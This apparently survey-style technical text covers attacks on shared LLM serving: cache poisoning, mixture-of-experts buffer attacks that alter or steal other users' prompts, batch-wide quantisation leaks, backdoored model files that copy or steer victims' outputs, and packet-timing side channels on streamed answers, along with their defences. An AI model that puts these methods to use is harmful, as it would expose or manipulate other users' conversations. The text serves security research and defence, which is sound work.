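*From Similarity to Vulnerability* concludes that defences face a persistent trade-off between efficiency and robustness. *LaCache*, published seven months later, is more encouraging. Its defence cut the attack's hit rate to zero, while the average time per question stayed close to that of an unprotected cache. The timing matters because a defence can always stop the attack by refusing every match. Suppose a hit takes 20 milliseconds and a miss takes 2 seconds. If the share of hits fell from 50% to 40%, the average would rise from 1.01 to 1.21 seconds. An average that barely moves suggests that most legitimate matches survived.

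That result covers only poisoning in which the attacker's text contains an injected instruction. It doesn't show that the defence would stop an attacker who knew how it worked and searched for texts that got past it. Hit rates for attacks also don't measure how often an honest customer gets the answer to a slightly different question.

Giving each customer a separate store of answers stops one customer from poisoning another's, whatever the threshold. But "customer" has to mean the person asking. If a bank has one account with the provider and all its chatbot's users share the bank's store, any of those users can still plant an answer for the rest. For common questions, the bank could instead fill the store with answers its staff have approved, and let users read from it but not add to it.

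## Can requests in the same batch read or alter one another?

A provider that gives every customer a separate cache still processes their requests together in a batch, with one row of numbers for each token. Normally, one customer's rows don't affect another's, because attention covers only a request's own tokens and the other operations treat each row separately. But they can when an operation uses something the whole batch shares, such as the limited space in an expert or a common rounding scale.

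### Crowding out a victim's tokens

In a mixture-of-experts model, a small network called the router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to those with the highest scores. Some designs give each expert a buffer that holds a fixed number of tokens, so that no expert gets far more work than the rest.

Suppose a batch contains two requests of two tokens each, each expert's buffer holds two tokens, and all four tokens score highest with the same expert. The router assigns tokens in order, so if the attacker's request comes first, its two tokens fill that expert's buffer. Depending on the design, the victim's tokens then either skip the expert and reach the next layer without its contribution, or go to a lower-scoring expert. Either way, the attacker's request changes the values from which the model computes the victim's answer.

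Coming first in the batch doesn't fully protect the victim if each token goes to two experts. The router assigns every token's first choice before any second choices, so the attacker's first choices can take places that the victim's tokens needed for their second choices.

Hayes, Shumailov and Yona (2024), in *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts*, used this to change an answer from Mixtral 8x7B, an open model with eight experts per layer. Mixtral doesn't normally limit its buffers, so they added a limit of 38 tokens per expert for a batch of 96. The victim's prompt asked the model to solve "1+1=". The attacker controlled the other seven requests and always placed the victim's last. At each of 1,000 steps, the attacker changed a few of its own tokens at random and kept any change that reduced the right answer's lead. By step 60, the attacker's tokens had filled one expert's buffer and pushed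 out the only token the victim had there, and the model's most likely answer became "1".

The attack takes 420 requests from the attacker by step 60, and 7,000 over the whole search. At every step the attacker also needs the model's scores for the victim's prompt, so in practice it would have to know the prompt and rehearse the attack with its own copy of the prompt. The answer was also easy to change, because the model had given "2" a probability of 25.9% and "1" about 20%. The finished attack text also made the model get one of two similar sums wrong. The attack failed when the buffers held half the batch or more, and it also failed when Hayes and colleagues shuffled the order of the batch.

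### Reading a message through a tie

In *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) used the experts' limited buffers to recover text from users' prompts. Their attack works on expert-choice routing, in which each expert takes a fixed number of the tokens that score highest for it across the whole batch.

The attacker knows the start of the victim's message and wants to learn the next token. The attacker sends a probe made of that start and a guess, along with enough filler tokens that score very high with one expert to fill all but one place in its buffer. The guess and the victim's token then compete for the last place.

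If the guess is wrong, the two tokens have different scores, and the higher-scoring one gets the place regardless of batch order. If the guess is right, the two tokens match, as does everything before them, so their scores tie and the software gives the place to whichever comes first. The attacker therefore runs the batch twice, once with its probe ahead of the victim's message and once with it behind. The probe's routing at that expert changes only if the guess was right, and the attacker can detect the change in the probe's output.

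The test used the 1,000 most common English words as secret messages, spelled out letter by letter. The attack recovered 996 of them in full, using up to about 100 queries per letter on average. Checking a complete message the attacker already suspected took two queries.

The attacker had to consider only 27 possible tokens, the lowercase letters and the space. Trying all 32,000 tokens in Mixtral's vocabulary would take over a thousand times as many queries, although using a language model to predict likely words would reduce this. Yona and colleagues also used only Mixtral's first two layers, switched them to expert-choice routing and rounded some of the model's numbers so that ties would occur. To interpret each reply, the attacker ran a local copy of the model through the possible combinations of experts. Two layers of eight experts allow $2^{16}$, or 65,536, combinations, but 30 layers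 would allow $2^{240}$.

The attacker also had to control the order of each batch and have the victim's message in it for every guess. Yona and colleagues say the attack is not currently feasible against real systems.

### Routing in current models

Both attacks need routing in which other people's tokens can displace the victim's, and the main open models of 2025 and 2026 don't seem to use it in commercial service. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested three large mixture-of-experts models in *CoRun*: Qwen3-235B-A22B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hy3. They ran 32 prompts alone and then together in a batch, using a system that removes ordinary rounding differences. Every token and every log-probability matched. If one prompt's tokens had displaced another's, some of the log-probabilities should have changed. The test covered at most eight output tokens per prompt.

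vLLM has an optional mode that makes answers independent of the batch. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* lists the models on which its developers have verified this, and they include DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-120b and several mixture-of-experts versions of Qwen3. In the first layers of DeepSeek's newer model, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a fixed hash of each token's number determines its experts, so nobody else's text can influence that choice.

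This evidence doesn't cover the large closed models, since their makers publish little about routing. An operator could also add buffer limits to an open model to use its hardware more evenly.

### A rounding scale for the whole batch

Quantisation can connect customers even in a model without experts. A provider can choose the rounding scale for the model's weights in advance, but the intermediate numbers, or activations, change with every request. Dynamic quantisation chooses their scale while the model runs. In the common 8-bit version, if $X$ contains the activations of the whole batch, the engine divides their range into 255 steps of size

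$$\alpha=\frac{\max(X)-\min(X)}{255}$$

and rounds every number to the nearest step.

Suppose one of the attacker's activations is 0.314. If the numbers in the batch run from 0 to 2.55, each step is 0.01 and the engine rounds 0.314 to 0.31. If a larger number in the victim's token extends the range to 5.10, each step is 0.02 and the engine rounds 0.314 to 0.32. The difference carries through the later layers into the attacker's output.

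In *Leak Your Data Across the Batch*, Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) call this effect Quantamination and use it to recover a victim's text. The attacker and victim share a batch of two while the model generates both answers, so each step processes one token from each. The attacker records the log-probability of the top token in its own output, then repeats the step on a local copy of the model, trying different candidates for the victim's token until the log-probability matches to within a millionth. The attacker uses a language model to rank the candidates and tries the most likely ones first.

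An attacker searching a shared cache has to send the service a request for every guess. In this attack, if the model is open, the attacker can test every guess on its own computer, so rate limits don't slow it down and the provider sees nothing unusual. If the model is closed, the attacker has to test its guesses through the interface, in batches that contain only its own requests.

Foerster and colleagues tested secrets of up to 20 tokens, with 100 runs for each combination of model and text:

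| Model | Source of the secret text | Runs finished within four hours | Tokens correct in finished runs | Guesses per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-1M | Children's stories | 100 | 100% | 424 |
| TinyStories-1M | Wikipedia | 12 | 99.6% | 8,095 |
| TinyStories-1M | News | 8 | 100% | 7,489 |
| Pythia-70M | Wikipedia | 96 | 99.6% | 1,343 |
| SmolLM2-135M | Wikipedia | 88 | 100% | 985 |

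The 99.6% to 100% accuracy therefore excludes runs that timed out. Timeouts were rare when the model had been trained on similar text, but 92 of 100 runs timed out when a model trained only on children's stories was used to guess news text. All three models are tiny, the largest with 135 million parameters.

The attack recovers the model's output for the victim, but not the victim's prompt. In the tests, no prompt came before the secret. On a real service, the victim's activations also depend on the prompt, so an attacker would probably need to know the prompt to reproduce them with the local copy.

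Another experiment in the paper shows that the method relies heavily on exact matches. When the victim submitted a picture of a handwritten digit and the attacker had that picture among 10,000 candidates, the attack found it every time on the two deeper networks. Without the exact picture, the attacker's best guess at the digit was right 10% to 16% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing.

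### Which settings share a scale

In their survey of serving software, Foerster and colleagues found batch-wide scales in four widely used systems:

| Software | Setting with a batch-wide scale | How an operator gets it |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM | 8-bit floating point, converted while serving ("fp8") | Default for this kind of quantisation |
| SGLang | "fp8dq-per_tensor" | Optional |
| ONNX Runtime | "quantize_dynamic" | Default for this function |
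| PyTorch | "PerTensor" quantisation | Default for its quantisation tools |

The floating-point settings round to a different grid from the one in the formula, but they also take their scale from the whole batch. Operators aren't affected if they don't quantise activations or if they fix the activation scale in advance, as NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM does by default.

The leak disappears if the engine computes a separate scale $\alpha$ for each token, using only the numbers in that token's row. If the attacker's row runs from 0 to 1, its 0.314 becomes 80/255, or about 0.3137, whatever the victim sends. This change also improves accuracy, because a very large number in one request no longer makes the rounding coarser for everyone. It can save time too, because the graphics processor doesn't have to coordinate a search for the largest number in the batch. vLLM and SGLang already use separate scales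 in their usual 8-bit integer modes. To get them in vLLM's floating-point mode, the operator has to prepare the model with a separate tool.

Batch-wide scales are common in models shared online. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (Küchler, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) reports an automatic check of 1,680 model files from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The checker found that 269 mixed information between requests, in every case because a dynamic quantisation step took its range from the whole batch. It proved 361 free of such mixing and reached no verdict on the remaining 1,050.

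### Models built to mix requests

That paper is mainly about leaks deliberately put into a model. Many model files contain both the weights and the list of operations to perform. An attacker who can edit the list before an operator installs the model can add an operation that copies data from one customer's rows to another's.

The backdoor stays inactive until a prompt starts with a secret command. To detect the command, the altered model adds up some of the first keys in the KV cache and compares the sum with a stored number. Küchler and colleagues built three versions. One sends the victim's output to the attacker, and another replaces the victim's output with the attacker's. Both work every time the attacker and a victim are in the same batch, because they only copy numbers.

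The third version steers the answer by changing the calculation on the victim's rows. It can make the model repeat the victim's question before answering, so an attacker who also copies the output gets the prompt too. In tests on three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, the best placement of the backdoor made the model repeat the question in 93% to 100% of cases, refuse a request in every case, and threaten to report the user to a security team in at least 99% of cases.

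This attack needs no guesses or precise measurements, but somebody has to tamper with the model first. Sealed hardware that keeps the provider from reading prompts might not prevent it, because the copying happens inside the model's calculation.

The checker that Küchler and colleagues ran on Hugging Face files was designed to catch these backdoors. It labels each customer's input with a number and tracks the labels through every operation. For each result, it stores only the lowest and highest labels that could have influenced it. If both are 3, the result depends on customer 3 alone. If they are 3 and 7, the operation has mixed data from different customers, and the checker reports a leak if such a result reaches anyone's output. Checking took less than 30 minutes even for the most complex models.

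A clean result holds only for the batch size and input length the operator checked. A backdoor could activate only at a different size, so an operator has to check every version of the model it runs. The checker also doesn't cover timing leaks.

### Why temperature zero can give different answers

Other people's requests can change an answer even when nobody has tampered with the model and every token has its own scale. At temperature zero, the engine picks the token with the highest logit, so the same prompt should always give the same answer. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested this by asking Qwen3-235B-A22B 1,000 times to "Tell me about Richard Feynman", and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. After that, 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

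The cause is rounding. A computer keeps a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, if a machine keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4 from left to right, it rounds away each 0.4 and gets 100. If it adds them in pairs, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, 0.4 + 0.4 gives 0.8, and the total of 100.8 rounds to 101.

Graphics processors change the order of additions to save time. When a batch has only one row, the processor may split that row's sum between two cores and combine the halves, whereas with many rows each core can add up whole rows by itself. The number of requests in the batch therefore affects the order of additions and the last digits of each logit. If two tokens have almost equal logits, this can change which one has the higher logit.

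Once one token changes, the model continues from different text, so the answers soon diverge. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests alone and again on a server with other traffic. The two answers to a request often matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference most had almost no matching tokens at the same positions. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the problem is worst in reasoning models, where an early rounding difference can lead to a different chain of thought and affect accuracy.

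This kind of rounding doesn't transmit other customers' text. As Gond and colleagues explain, a token's result varies with the order in which the processor adds up that token's own numbers, not with the values in other rows. The effect therefore passes the test that Sun and Xiao proposed, at least within a single step, because replacing the victim's text with another of the same length leaves the size of the batch unchanged. An attacker might learn something about how busy the server is. It could also send extra traffic to disturb other people's answers, but couldn't choose what they changed to. (The same noise makes it harder for customers to check which model they are getting.)

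### What batch-invariant computation costs

An engine can prevent these differences with batch-invariant computation, which adds each row's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. This is slower because no single order is fast for every batch size. Always splitting the sums across cores adds unnecessary work on large batches, while never splitting them leaves many cores idle on small ones.

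The measured cost varies widely with the model, the hardware and the quality of the code:

| Source | What it measured | Ordinary engine | Batch-invariant engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | Time for 1,000 short answers from Qwen3-8B | 26 seconds | 42 seconds |
| Gond and colleagues | Output for 11 requests at once | 931 tokens a second | 415 tokens a second |
| Zhao and colleagues | One decode step for 32 requests | 19.4 milliseconds | 88.4 milliseconds |

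In Gond and colleagues' test, only one of the 11 customers had asked for repeatable answers, but all 11 requests slowed down because the batch ran as a unit. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a smaller average slowdown for SGLang's deterministic mode, 34% more time, but still recommends the mode mainly for debugging and reproducing results. vLLM's equivalent is optional and in beta.

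Two newer designs keep the fast code and control when it runs. The system in *LLM-42* generates tokens the ordinary way, then recomputes them in groups of a fixed size so that the order of additions stays the same. If a token differs, the system resumes from the last one that matched. It never had to go back for more than half of the requests, and it skips the check for customers who don't ask for repeatable answers.

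Zhao and colleagues instead keep the batch size constant. Their system processes each prompt alone and fills empty places in the decode batch with dummy tokens, up to 256 in their tests. This cut the 88.4-millisecond step to 32.6 milliseconds and raised total output by 15% to 324% over the batch-invariant engine. It suits large jobs that keep most places busy. With a single active request, it was slower than the batch-invariant engine once the batch had more than 64 places. Prompts also wait for one another, so response times can still reveal what is in the queue.

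Fixing the order of additions doesn't make a batch-wide quantisation scale safe, because the victim's numbers affect the rounding before the additions begin. A fixed order could even help the attacker by removing noise. Foerster and colleagues sent one short prompt 20 times at temperature zero to a commercial provider through OpenRouter, and the log-probabilities varied visibly between replies. Their attack looks for matches to within a millionth, so variation like this would probably defeat it, though they didn't try it on a live service.

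### Sharing a batch with a chosen victim

On a busy service, every customer's requests share batches with those of strangers. An attacker may also be able to share a batch with a particular victim, but this takes more effort. Suppose a provider runs 50 copies of a model and assigns requests at random. Each of the attacker's requests has a 2% chance of reaching the copy serving the victim. With 150 requests running at once, the chance that at least one reaches that copy is $1-0.98^{150}$, or about 95%. Foerster and colleagues point out that requests in the same batch normally stay together until one of them finishes. An attacker who knows how the victim's prompt begins might need fewer requests if the service sends prompts with the same opening to the same machine.

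Controlling the rest of the batch is much harder. Foerster and colleagues suggest that an attacker could fill all the other places with copies of one request, which would recreate their batch of two. But if the attacker sends half of all the traffic and the server fills a batch of 32 at random, the chance that the other 31 requests all belong to the attacker is $2^{-31}$, or about one in two billion. Any other user's request can change the common scale or take a place in an expert's buffer, and the attacker can't reproduce these effects without knowing the request's text. The tie-breaking attack also needs the victim to resend the same message for every guess, so it could work only on something like an automated job that keeps sending the same text.

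These attacks are more plausible on a small server. A company's internal model may have only two users late in the evening, and one of them may know that the other is working. Even then, the attacks would work only if the operator used buffer limits or a batch-wide scale, and if the attacker had an exact copy of the model or could send many test queries.

A backdoor that copies outputs also works in a batch with many requests, although the attacker can't easily choose whose output it copies. Küchler and colleagues think code review makes such tampering less likely at the leading AI companies. They think the main risk comes from third parties who convert or fine-tune open models and share the results, and they advise operators to get models from trusted sources and check each file before serving it.

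## What can an eavesdropper learn from the timing and size of a streamed answer?

An eavesdropper can record the size and timing of the encrypted packets between a victim and the service without sharing a cache or a batch with the victim. The eavesdropper could be someone on the same wireless network, the operator of a router or the victim's internet provider.

Web services normally encrypt traffic with a protocol called TLS. Its usual modern ciphers produce one encrypted byte for each byte of text and add a constant $C$:

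$$\text{size of encrypted message}=\text{size of original message}+C.$$

Timing and size reveal only the total length of an answer sent in one piece, but they reveal much more about a streamed answer, because the service sends each token, or small group of tokens, as soon as it is ready.

In *NETECHO*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that each packet from DeepSeek's chatbot contained one token and 102 bytes of fixed data. DeepSeek's tokeniser splits the legal term "severability" into "sever" and "ability", so the word is sent in packets of 107 and 109 bytes. DeepSeek's programming interface put up to three tokens in a packet, with about 264 bytes of fixed data per token. A packet of 804 bytes therefore held three tokens totalling 12 characters.

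Many words have five letters, but few sensible texts fit the sequence of hundreds of lengths that a whole answer gives. *What Was Your Prompt?* (Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to turn such sequences back into text. *When Speculation Spills Secrets* (Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues, 2024) reports that this method reconstructed around 27% of answers.

### Why easy text arrives in bursts

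Speculative decoding, in which the large model checks several tokens from a cheap proposer (often a smaller model) in one pass, adds a second pattern. If the proposer gave a token probability $q$ and the large model gives it probability $p$, the engine accepts the token with probability

$$\min\left(1,\frac{p}{q}\right).$$

When the engine rejects a token, it also discards the proposals that follow. It then draws a replacement from the tokens that the proposer rated too low, with probability proportional to $p-q$.

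Suppose the proposer gives "Paris" a probability of 0.6 and "Lyon" 0.4, while the large model gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The engine always accepts "Paris" but accepts "Lyon" only one time in four, and replaces each rejected "Lyon" with "Paris". "Paris" therefore comes out with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.9, the same as with the large model alone.

The speed, however, depends on how well the two models agree. The chance of accepting a proposal is $\alpha=\sum\min(p,q)$, summed over all possible tokens, or 0.7 in this example. If $\alpha$ stays constant and the proposer suggests $k$ tokens at a time, each pass produces an average of

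$$\frac{1-\alpha^{k+1}}{1-\alpha}$$

tokens, including one that the large model supplies itself. With four proposals, easy text with $\alpha=0.9$ advances by 4.1 tokens per pass, and hard text with $\alpha=0.5$ by 1.9. A list of the numbers from 1 to 50 arrives in long bursts, while 50 random numbers trickle out. Depending on how the service sends its tokens, the eavesdropper sees a burst either as several packets close together or as one larger packet.

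### Timing attacks on ChatGPT and Claude

In *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, Carlini and Nasr (2024) first checked whether the speed of commercial models depended on the text. GPT-4 from June 2023 answered easy and hard requests equally fast, but GPT-4 Turbo from April 2024 answered easy ones twice as fast as hard ones. OpenAI hadn't said what technique it used, but an attacker doesn't need to know this to send the service many prompts, record the gaps between packets and train a classifier on them.

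| Service | What the attacker had to tell apart | Accuracy | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, programming interface | Two known prompts | 94.7% | 50% |
| Claude 3 Opus, programming interface | Two known prompts | 100% | 50% |
| ChatGPT website, GPT-4 and GPT-4o | Medical or programming question | 79% and 82% | 50% |
| ChatGPT website, GPT-4 and GPT-4o | Ten languages | 49% and 48% | 10% |

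The attack on Claude reached only 60% at first because Anthropic's server sometimes put several tokens into one packet, so the gaps between packets didn't always match the gaps between tokens. But each token added about 150 bytes to the packet, so Carlini and Nasr could count the tokens from the packet's size and correct the timings.

The two known prompts asked for 50 numbers in order or 50 random numbers, which suits the attack very well. The website tests are closer to real eavesdropping, though the attacker still knew that the user was asking about either medicine or programming. Such classifiers can also go out of date. After about a month, the one for GPT-3.5 did no better than guessing, probably because OpenAI had changed how it ran the model, but the ones for Claude still worked.

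Carlini and Nasr also considered an attacker who can add text to the victim's prompt but can't see the reply, such as a company whose app builds prompts on the user's device. On a local server, they hid a number between 1 and 1,000 in the prompt and appended questions about its first digit. The best question was "When looking at that number, is X the initial digit? Yes or no?" The small proposer always answered "no", while the large model was right 97% of the time. If the digit was X, the large model usually rejected the "no", and the next token came late. By trying different digits, the attacker could learn the first one and then move on to the second.

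### Recognising a question from packet sizes

Timings are noisy over a long connection, so Wei and colleagues used packet sizes to estimate how many tokens each pass produced. In their scenario, an eavesdropper on a medical chatbot knows the 50 questions that patients might ask. The eavesdropper asks the chatbot each question up to 30 times, trains a classifier on the packet sizes, and then tries to recognise a patient's question. Random guessing would be right 2% of the time.

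| Scheme | Where its proposals come from | Accuracy, temperature 0.3 | Accuracy, temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| REST | A store of earlier conversations | 100% | 99.6% |
| BiLD | A smaller model | 95.2% | 63.6% |
| LADE | Phrases the model has already produced | 91.6% | 61.2% |
| EAGLE | The large model's own internal features | 77.6% | 24% |

A higher temperature makes the answers vary more, so their patterns are harder to recognise. The EAGLE result comes from a vLLM server more than 1,500 miles from the client. There, a classifier that used only the gaps between packets got 14.4% right at temperature 0.3, and 6.4% when Wei and colleagues simulated a heavy load. Packet sizes don't change with load, so the size-based classifier's accuracy stayed the same.

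The attack is much more accurate when the eavesdropper knows the exact questions. When the patients rephrased them, accuracy fell to at most 40% for REST, 20% for BiLD and 18.8% for LADE.

Schneier on Security's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* reprinted the abstract of the paper's latest version in February 2026. That version adds a test in which the attacker trains on a separate list of 50 common diseases and has never seen the chatbot's questions. (The remote test with EAGLE is probably new too.) The attacker named a disease with overlapping symptoms 23% to 25% of the time for LADE and BiLD, and about 36% of the time for REST. Picking a disease from the list at random would succeed 6% of the time. Some information about the subject therefore leaks even when the attacker doesn't have the exact questions, but most of the attacker's guesses are wrong.

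A service that uses REST also leaks stored text to its own customers. When it produces several tokens in one pass, the ones REST proposed must have come from its store of earlier conversations. Wei and colleagues extracted about 200,000 different sequences in three hours by asking for text that continued phrases they had already found. An operator can avoid this by putting only public text in the store.

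### Whisper Leak: finding one topic among many

Surveillance usually means looking for a few conversations among many others. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested this on 28 commercial models by trying to detect a question about the legality of money laundering. They sent 100 phrasings of the question up to 100 times each, along with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They held out 20 of the phrasings for testing.

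They scored each classifier by its average precision over all levels of recall. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of target conversations that the attacker catches. The score was above 97% for 17 of the 28 models. Packet sizes were more useful than timings, with the best kind of classifier averaging about 97% on sizes alone and about 72% on timings alone.

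About half the test conversations were on the target topic, but in real traffic hardly any would be. Suppose an internet provider watches a million conversations, of which 100 are about money laundering. Its classifier catches half of those and raises a false alarm on one in a thousand of the rest. It therefore raises 50 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than 5% of its alarms are correct. If one conversation in ten were on the topic, 98% of its alarms would be correct. For 90% to be correct when the topic is this rare, the classifier could raise only one false alarm per 180,000 or so unrelated conversations.

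McDonald and Bar Or projected their results to this kind of traffic, with 10,000 unrelated conversations for each target. They reported 100% precision at 20% recall for 17 models, and also at 50% recall for eight of those, including GPT-4o mini served by OpenAI. For GPT-4o served by Microsoft, precision at 20% recall was only 0.4%.

The figures of 100% mean that the classifier raised no false alarms in the test, but the test was too small to show that false alarms would be rare enough. The published percentages suggest that the test included about 2,343 unrelated questions, a fifth of the total. A single false alarm among them would be a rate of more than four in 10,000 and would reduce precision at 50% recall to 10.5%, exactly the figure for four of the models. Even with no false alarms in the test, the true rate could be as high as about 0.13%, which would reduce precision at 50% recall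 to 4%. Microsoft also warns in its announcement of the research, *Whisper Leak* (2025), that the precision figures are projections limited by the data.

The unrelated questions covered a wide range of subjects, so the test doesn't show how often the classifier would confuse money laundering with a related subject such as tax evasion. On the other hand, accuracy improved with more training data, and a real eavesdropper could watch the same person over many conversations.

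### NetEcho: trying to recover the text

Zhang and colleagues tried to recover both the question and the answer. Their attacker first uses the same application as the victim and records thousands of conversations with their packet traces. NetEcho then works in four steps:

1. A classifier assigns the victim's trace to one of ten topics and retrieves recorded conversations with similar traces.
2. A local language model writes an answer in the style of those examples, using only tokens whose lengths fit the trace.
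3. A second model guesses what question would have produced that answer.
4. The attacker sends the guessed question to the application and adds the new conversation to the collection if its trace is closer to the victim's. The process then repeats, up to three times.

The table compares the recovered answers with the real ones character by character, and a score of 1 means they are identical. Before any reconstruction, the retrieved examples scored 0.32 on the medical data and 0.42 on the legal data.

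| Application | What the packets show | Right topic, medical and legal | Recovered answer, medical | Recovered answer, legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek chatbot | Length of each token | 98.2%, 92.9% | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| DeepSeek programming interface | Combined length of one to three tokens | 93.7%, 88.7% | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o programming interface | Combined length of about two tokens | 73.0%, 80.7% | 0.47 | 0.49 |
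| Chatbot built on GPT-4o | Length of each token | 92.0%, 89.2% | 0.85 | 0.86 |

The attack came close to the real text in three of the four cases where each token's length was visible. For GPT-4o's API, which grouped tokens, the recovered legal answers were only slightly closer to the real ones than the retrieved examples were.

The paper's 95% success rate is less impressive than it seems. Zhang and colleagues counted a recovery as successful if its similarity to the real conversation, averaged over several measures, was at least 0.5. On the same measures, the retrieved examples already averaged 0.69 for the medical data and 0.52 for the legal data, so an attacker who only copied a similar old conversation would often have succeeded.

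Every victim's conversation was also on a topic the attacker had prepared for, so the study gives no false-alarm rate for ordinary traffic. But the attack is cheap. Recovering 1,200 conversations took about $55 in fees to model providers and 150 hours of GPU time.

### Which model, and what kind of task?

The newest measurements come from Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*. They ran ten open models on their own server and recorded 60,000 encrypted exchanges. Given one trace, a classifier correctly identified the model about 96% of the time, even for prompts that were not in its training data. Using only the sizes and durations of bursts, it was right 94% of the time.

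Recognising the kind of request was harder. With six categories, including code, mathematics and summaries, a classifier given only the reply was right 67% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. It often confused code with mathematics.

The traffic of AI agents working together can also reveal what kind of task they are doing. Pouryousef and colleagues tried to identify which of ten kinds of task a group was doing, including bug fixing and contract analysis. Using a single agent's traffic, they were right 66.5% or 78% of the time, depending on how the agents were organised. An attacker would probably do worse against a commercial service, because the experiment had little of the noise of a real internet connection and the eavesdropper knew where each task began and ended.

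### Padding, grouping and extra packets

A service can add meaningless text to each packet to disguise its size, hold back tokens and send them in groups, or inject fake packets. Researchers have tested all three defences. The tests on GPT-4o mini use the *Whisper Leak* score, and those on LADE and REST measure the share of the 50 medical questions that the attacker recognised at temperature 0.8.

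| Defence | Tested on | Before | After | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | GPT-4o mini on Azure | 97.5% | 92.9% | Not measured |
| Random padding, up to 48 bytes | LADE; REST | 65.6%; 100% | 3.6%; 27.2% | Text in each packet grows 5 to 8 times |
| Padding to 1,024 bytes | LADE; REST | 65.6%; 100% | 3.2%; 2% | Text in each packet grows 230 times |
| Groups of 5 tokens | GPT-4o mini from OpenAI | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in jumps |
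| Tokens of 20 passes together | LADE; REST | 65%; 100% | 9.2%; 52% | Longer waits between pieces of text |
| Injected packets | GPT-4o mini from OpenAI | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

The factor of 230 is too high an estimate of how much full padding increases traffic, because it is based only on the text of the tokens. If a packet carries 264 bytes of fixed data, as on DeepSeek's interface, padding a short token to 1,024 bytes makes the whole packet about five times as large. Random padding of up to 48 bytes adds less than 10% to the packet's size.

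Even a drop of four or five points in the *Whisper Leak* score matters when the topic is rare. In the main test, the attack scored 93.4% against GPT-4o mini on Azure, but its projected precision was only 2.3% at 10% recall. This supports McDonald and Bar Or's judgement that random padding probably removes the practical risk for now. An attacker with more data or a better classifier could recover some of the lost points.

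If a service pads every token to the same size, an eavesdropper can still tell from packet sizes how many tokens each pass produced. Against this defence, Wei and colleagues still recognised 40% to 50% of questions with LADE and about 80% with BiLD at temperature 0.3. To hide the count, the service has to pad each packet to the size of the largest possible burst.

Grouping worked well for most of the models that McDonald and Bar Or simulated, though not for GPT-4o mini. Grouping also delays the text. If a pass takes 30 milliseconds and the service holds back the tokens of 20 passes, new text appears only every 0.6 seconds.

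Fake packets help only if there are many of them. When Zhang and colleagues used them to increase the number of packets by up to 20%, the accuracy of their topic classifier fell by about 2% on average. With as many fake packets as real ones, it fell to between 12% and 39%, compared with 10% for guessing.

None of these methods fully hides the timing. Carlini and Nasr propose sending one token at fixed intervals, or an empty message when no token is ready. An interval of 10 milliseconds causes almost no delay but uses 50% to 300% more bandwidth. At 80 milliseconds, the extra bandwidth falls below 10%, and each token arrives 4 to 13 milliseconds later on average. The empty messages must be the same size as the real ones. An eavesdropper can still learn the length of the whole answer unless the service keeps sending messages after the answer ends.

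### Who adopted what

Cloudflare added random padding in March 2024, after the work of Weiss and colleagues. McDonald and Bar Or began warning 28 providers about Whisper Leak in June 2025. OpenAI responded in August by adding an "obfuscation" field of random text, varying in length, to its streamed replies. xAI also fixed the problem in August, but McDonald and Bar Or don't say how. Mistral added a field similar to OpenAI's, called "p", in September, and Microsoft made the same change as OpenAI on Azure in October. Other providers declined to act or never replied. Google, Anthropic and Alibaba already grouped tokens, probably for efficiency rather than privacy.

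Zhang and colleagues gave a less favourable assessment in October 2025. They found strong protection on the chatbot websites of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which grouped and padded tokens into packets of several thousand bytes, but the only programming interface they knew to use padding was Cloudflare's. They may have recorded OpenAI's traffic before the company added the new field.

Even when a provider protects its interface, an application built on it may be exposed. The application's server removes the padding from the provider's stream and often sends the text on to its own users one token at a time. In the NetEcho tests, the eavesdropper identified the medical topic 73% of the time when watching GPT-4o's own interface and 92% of the time with a chatbot built on it. The company running the chatbot therefore has to add its own padding, which common web frameworks didn't support.

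Microsoft advises people with sensitive questions to avoid untrusted networks, use a virtual private network or turn off streaming. Without streaming, an eavesdropper sees only the total size of the answer and how long it took. But the user must then wait for the whole answer before seeing any of it, which takes ten seconds for 500 tokens at 50 tokens a second.

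## Can one customer's requests slow the service for everyone?

Customers who share a machine share its computing time and memory, so one of them might use enough of both to slow down the rest. The usual denial-of-service attack floods a server with requests. An algorithmic denial-of-service attack needs fewer requests, because the attacker chooses inputs that take far more work to process than to send.

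Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020) applied this idea to neural networks in *Sponge Examples*. They noticed that two inputs of the same size can need very different amounts of computation. For example, a common English tokeniser splits the 16-letter word "Athazagoraphobia" into four tokens, but a single typing mistake raises that to seven. An unusual input can also lead to a long answer, and the model has to run again for every extra token. The inputs they found often raised a language model's energy use and response time by a factor of 30.

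They also tried this on a live service, Microsoft's Azure translator. Inputs of 50 characters produced translations of thousands of characters, and the response time for the attacker's own requests rose from 1 millisecond to as much as 6 seconds. The team sent one request at a time, so the test doesn't show whether other customers' requests would have slowed too.

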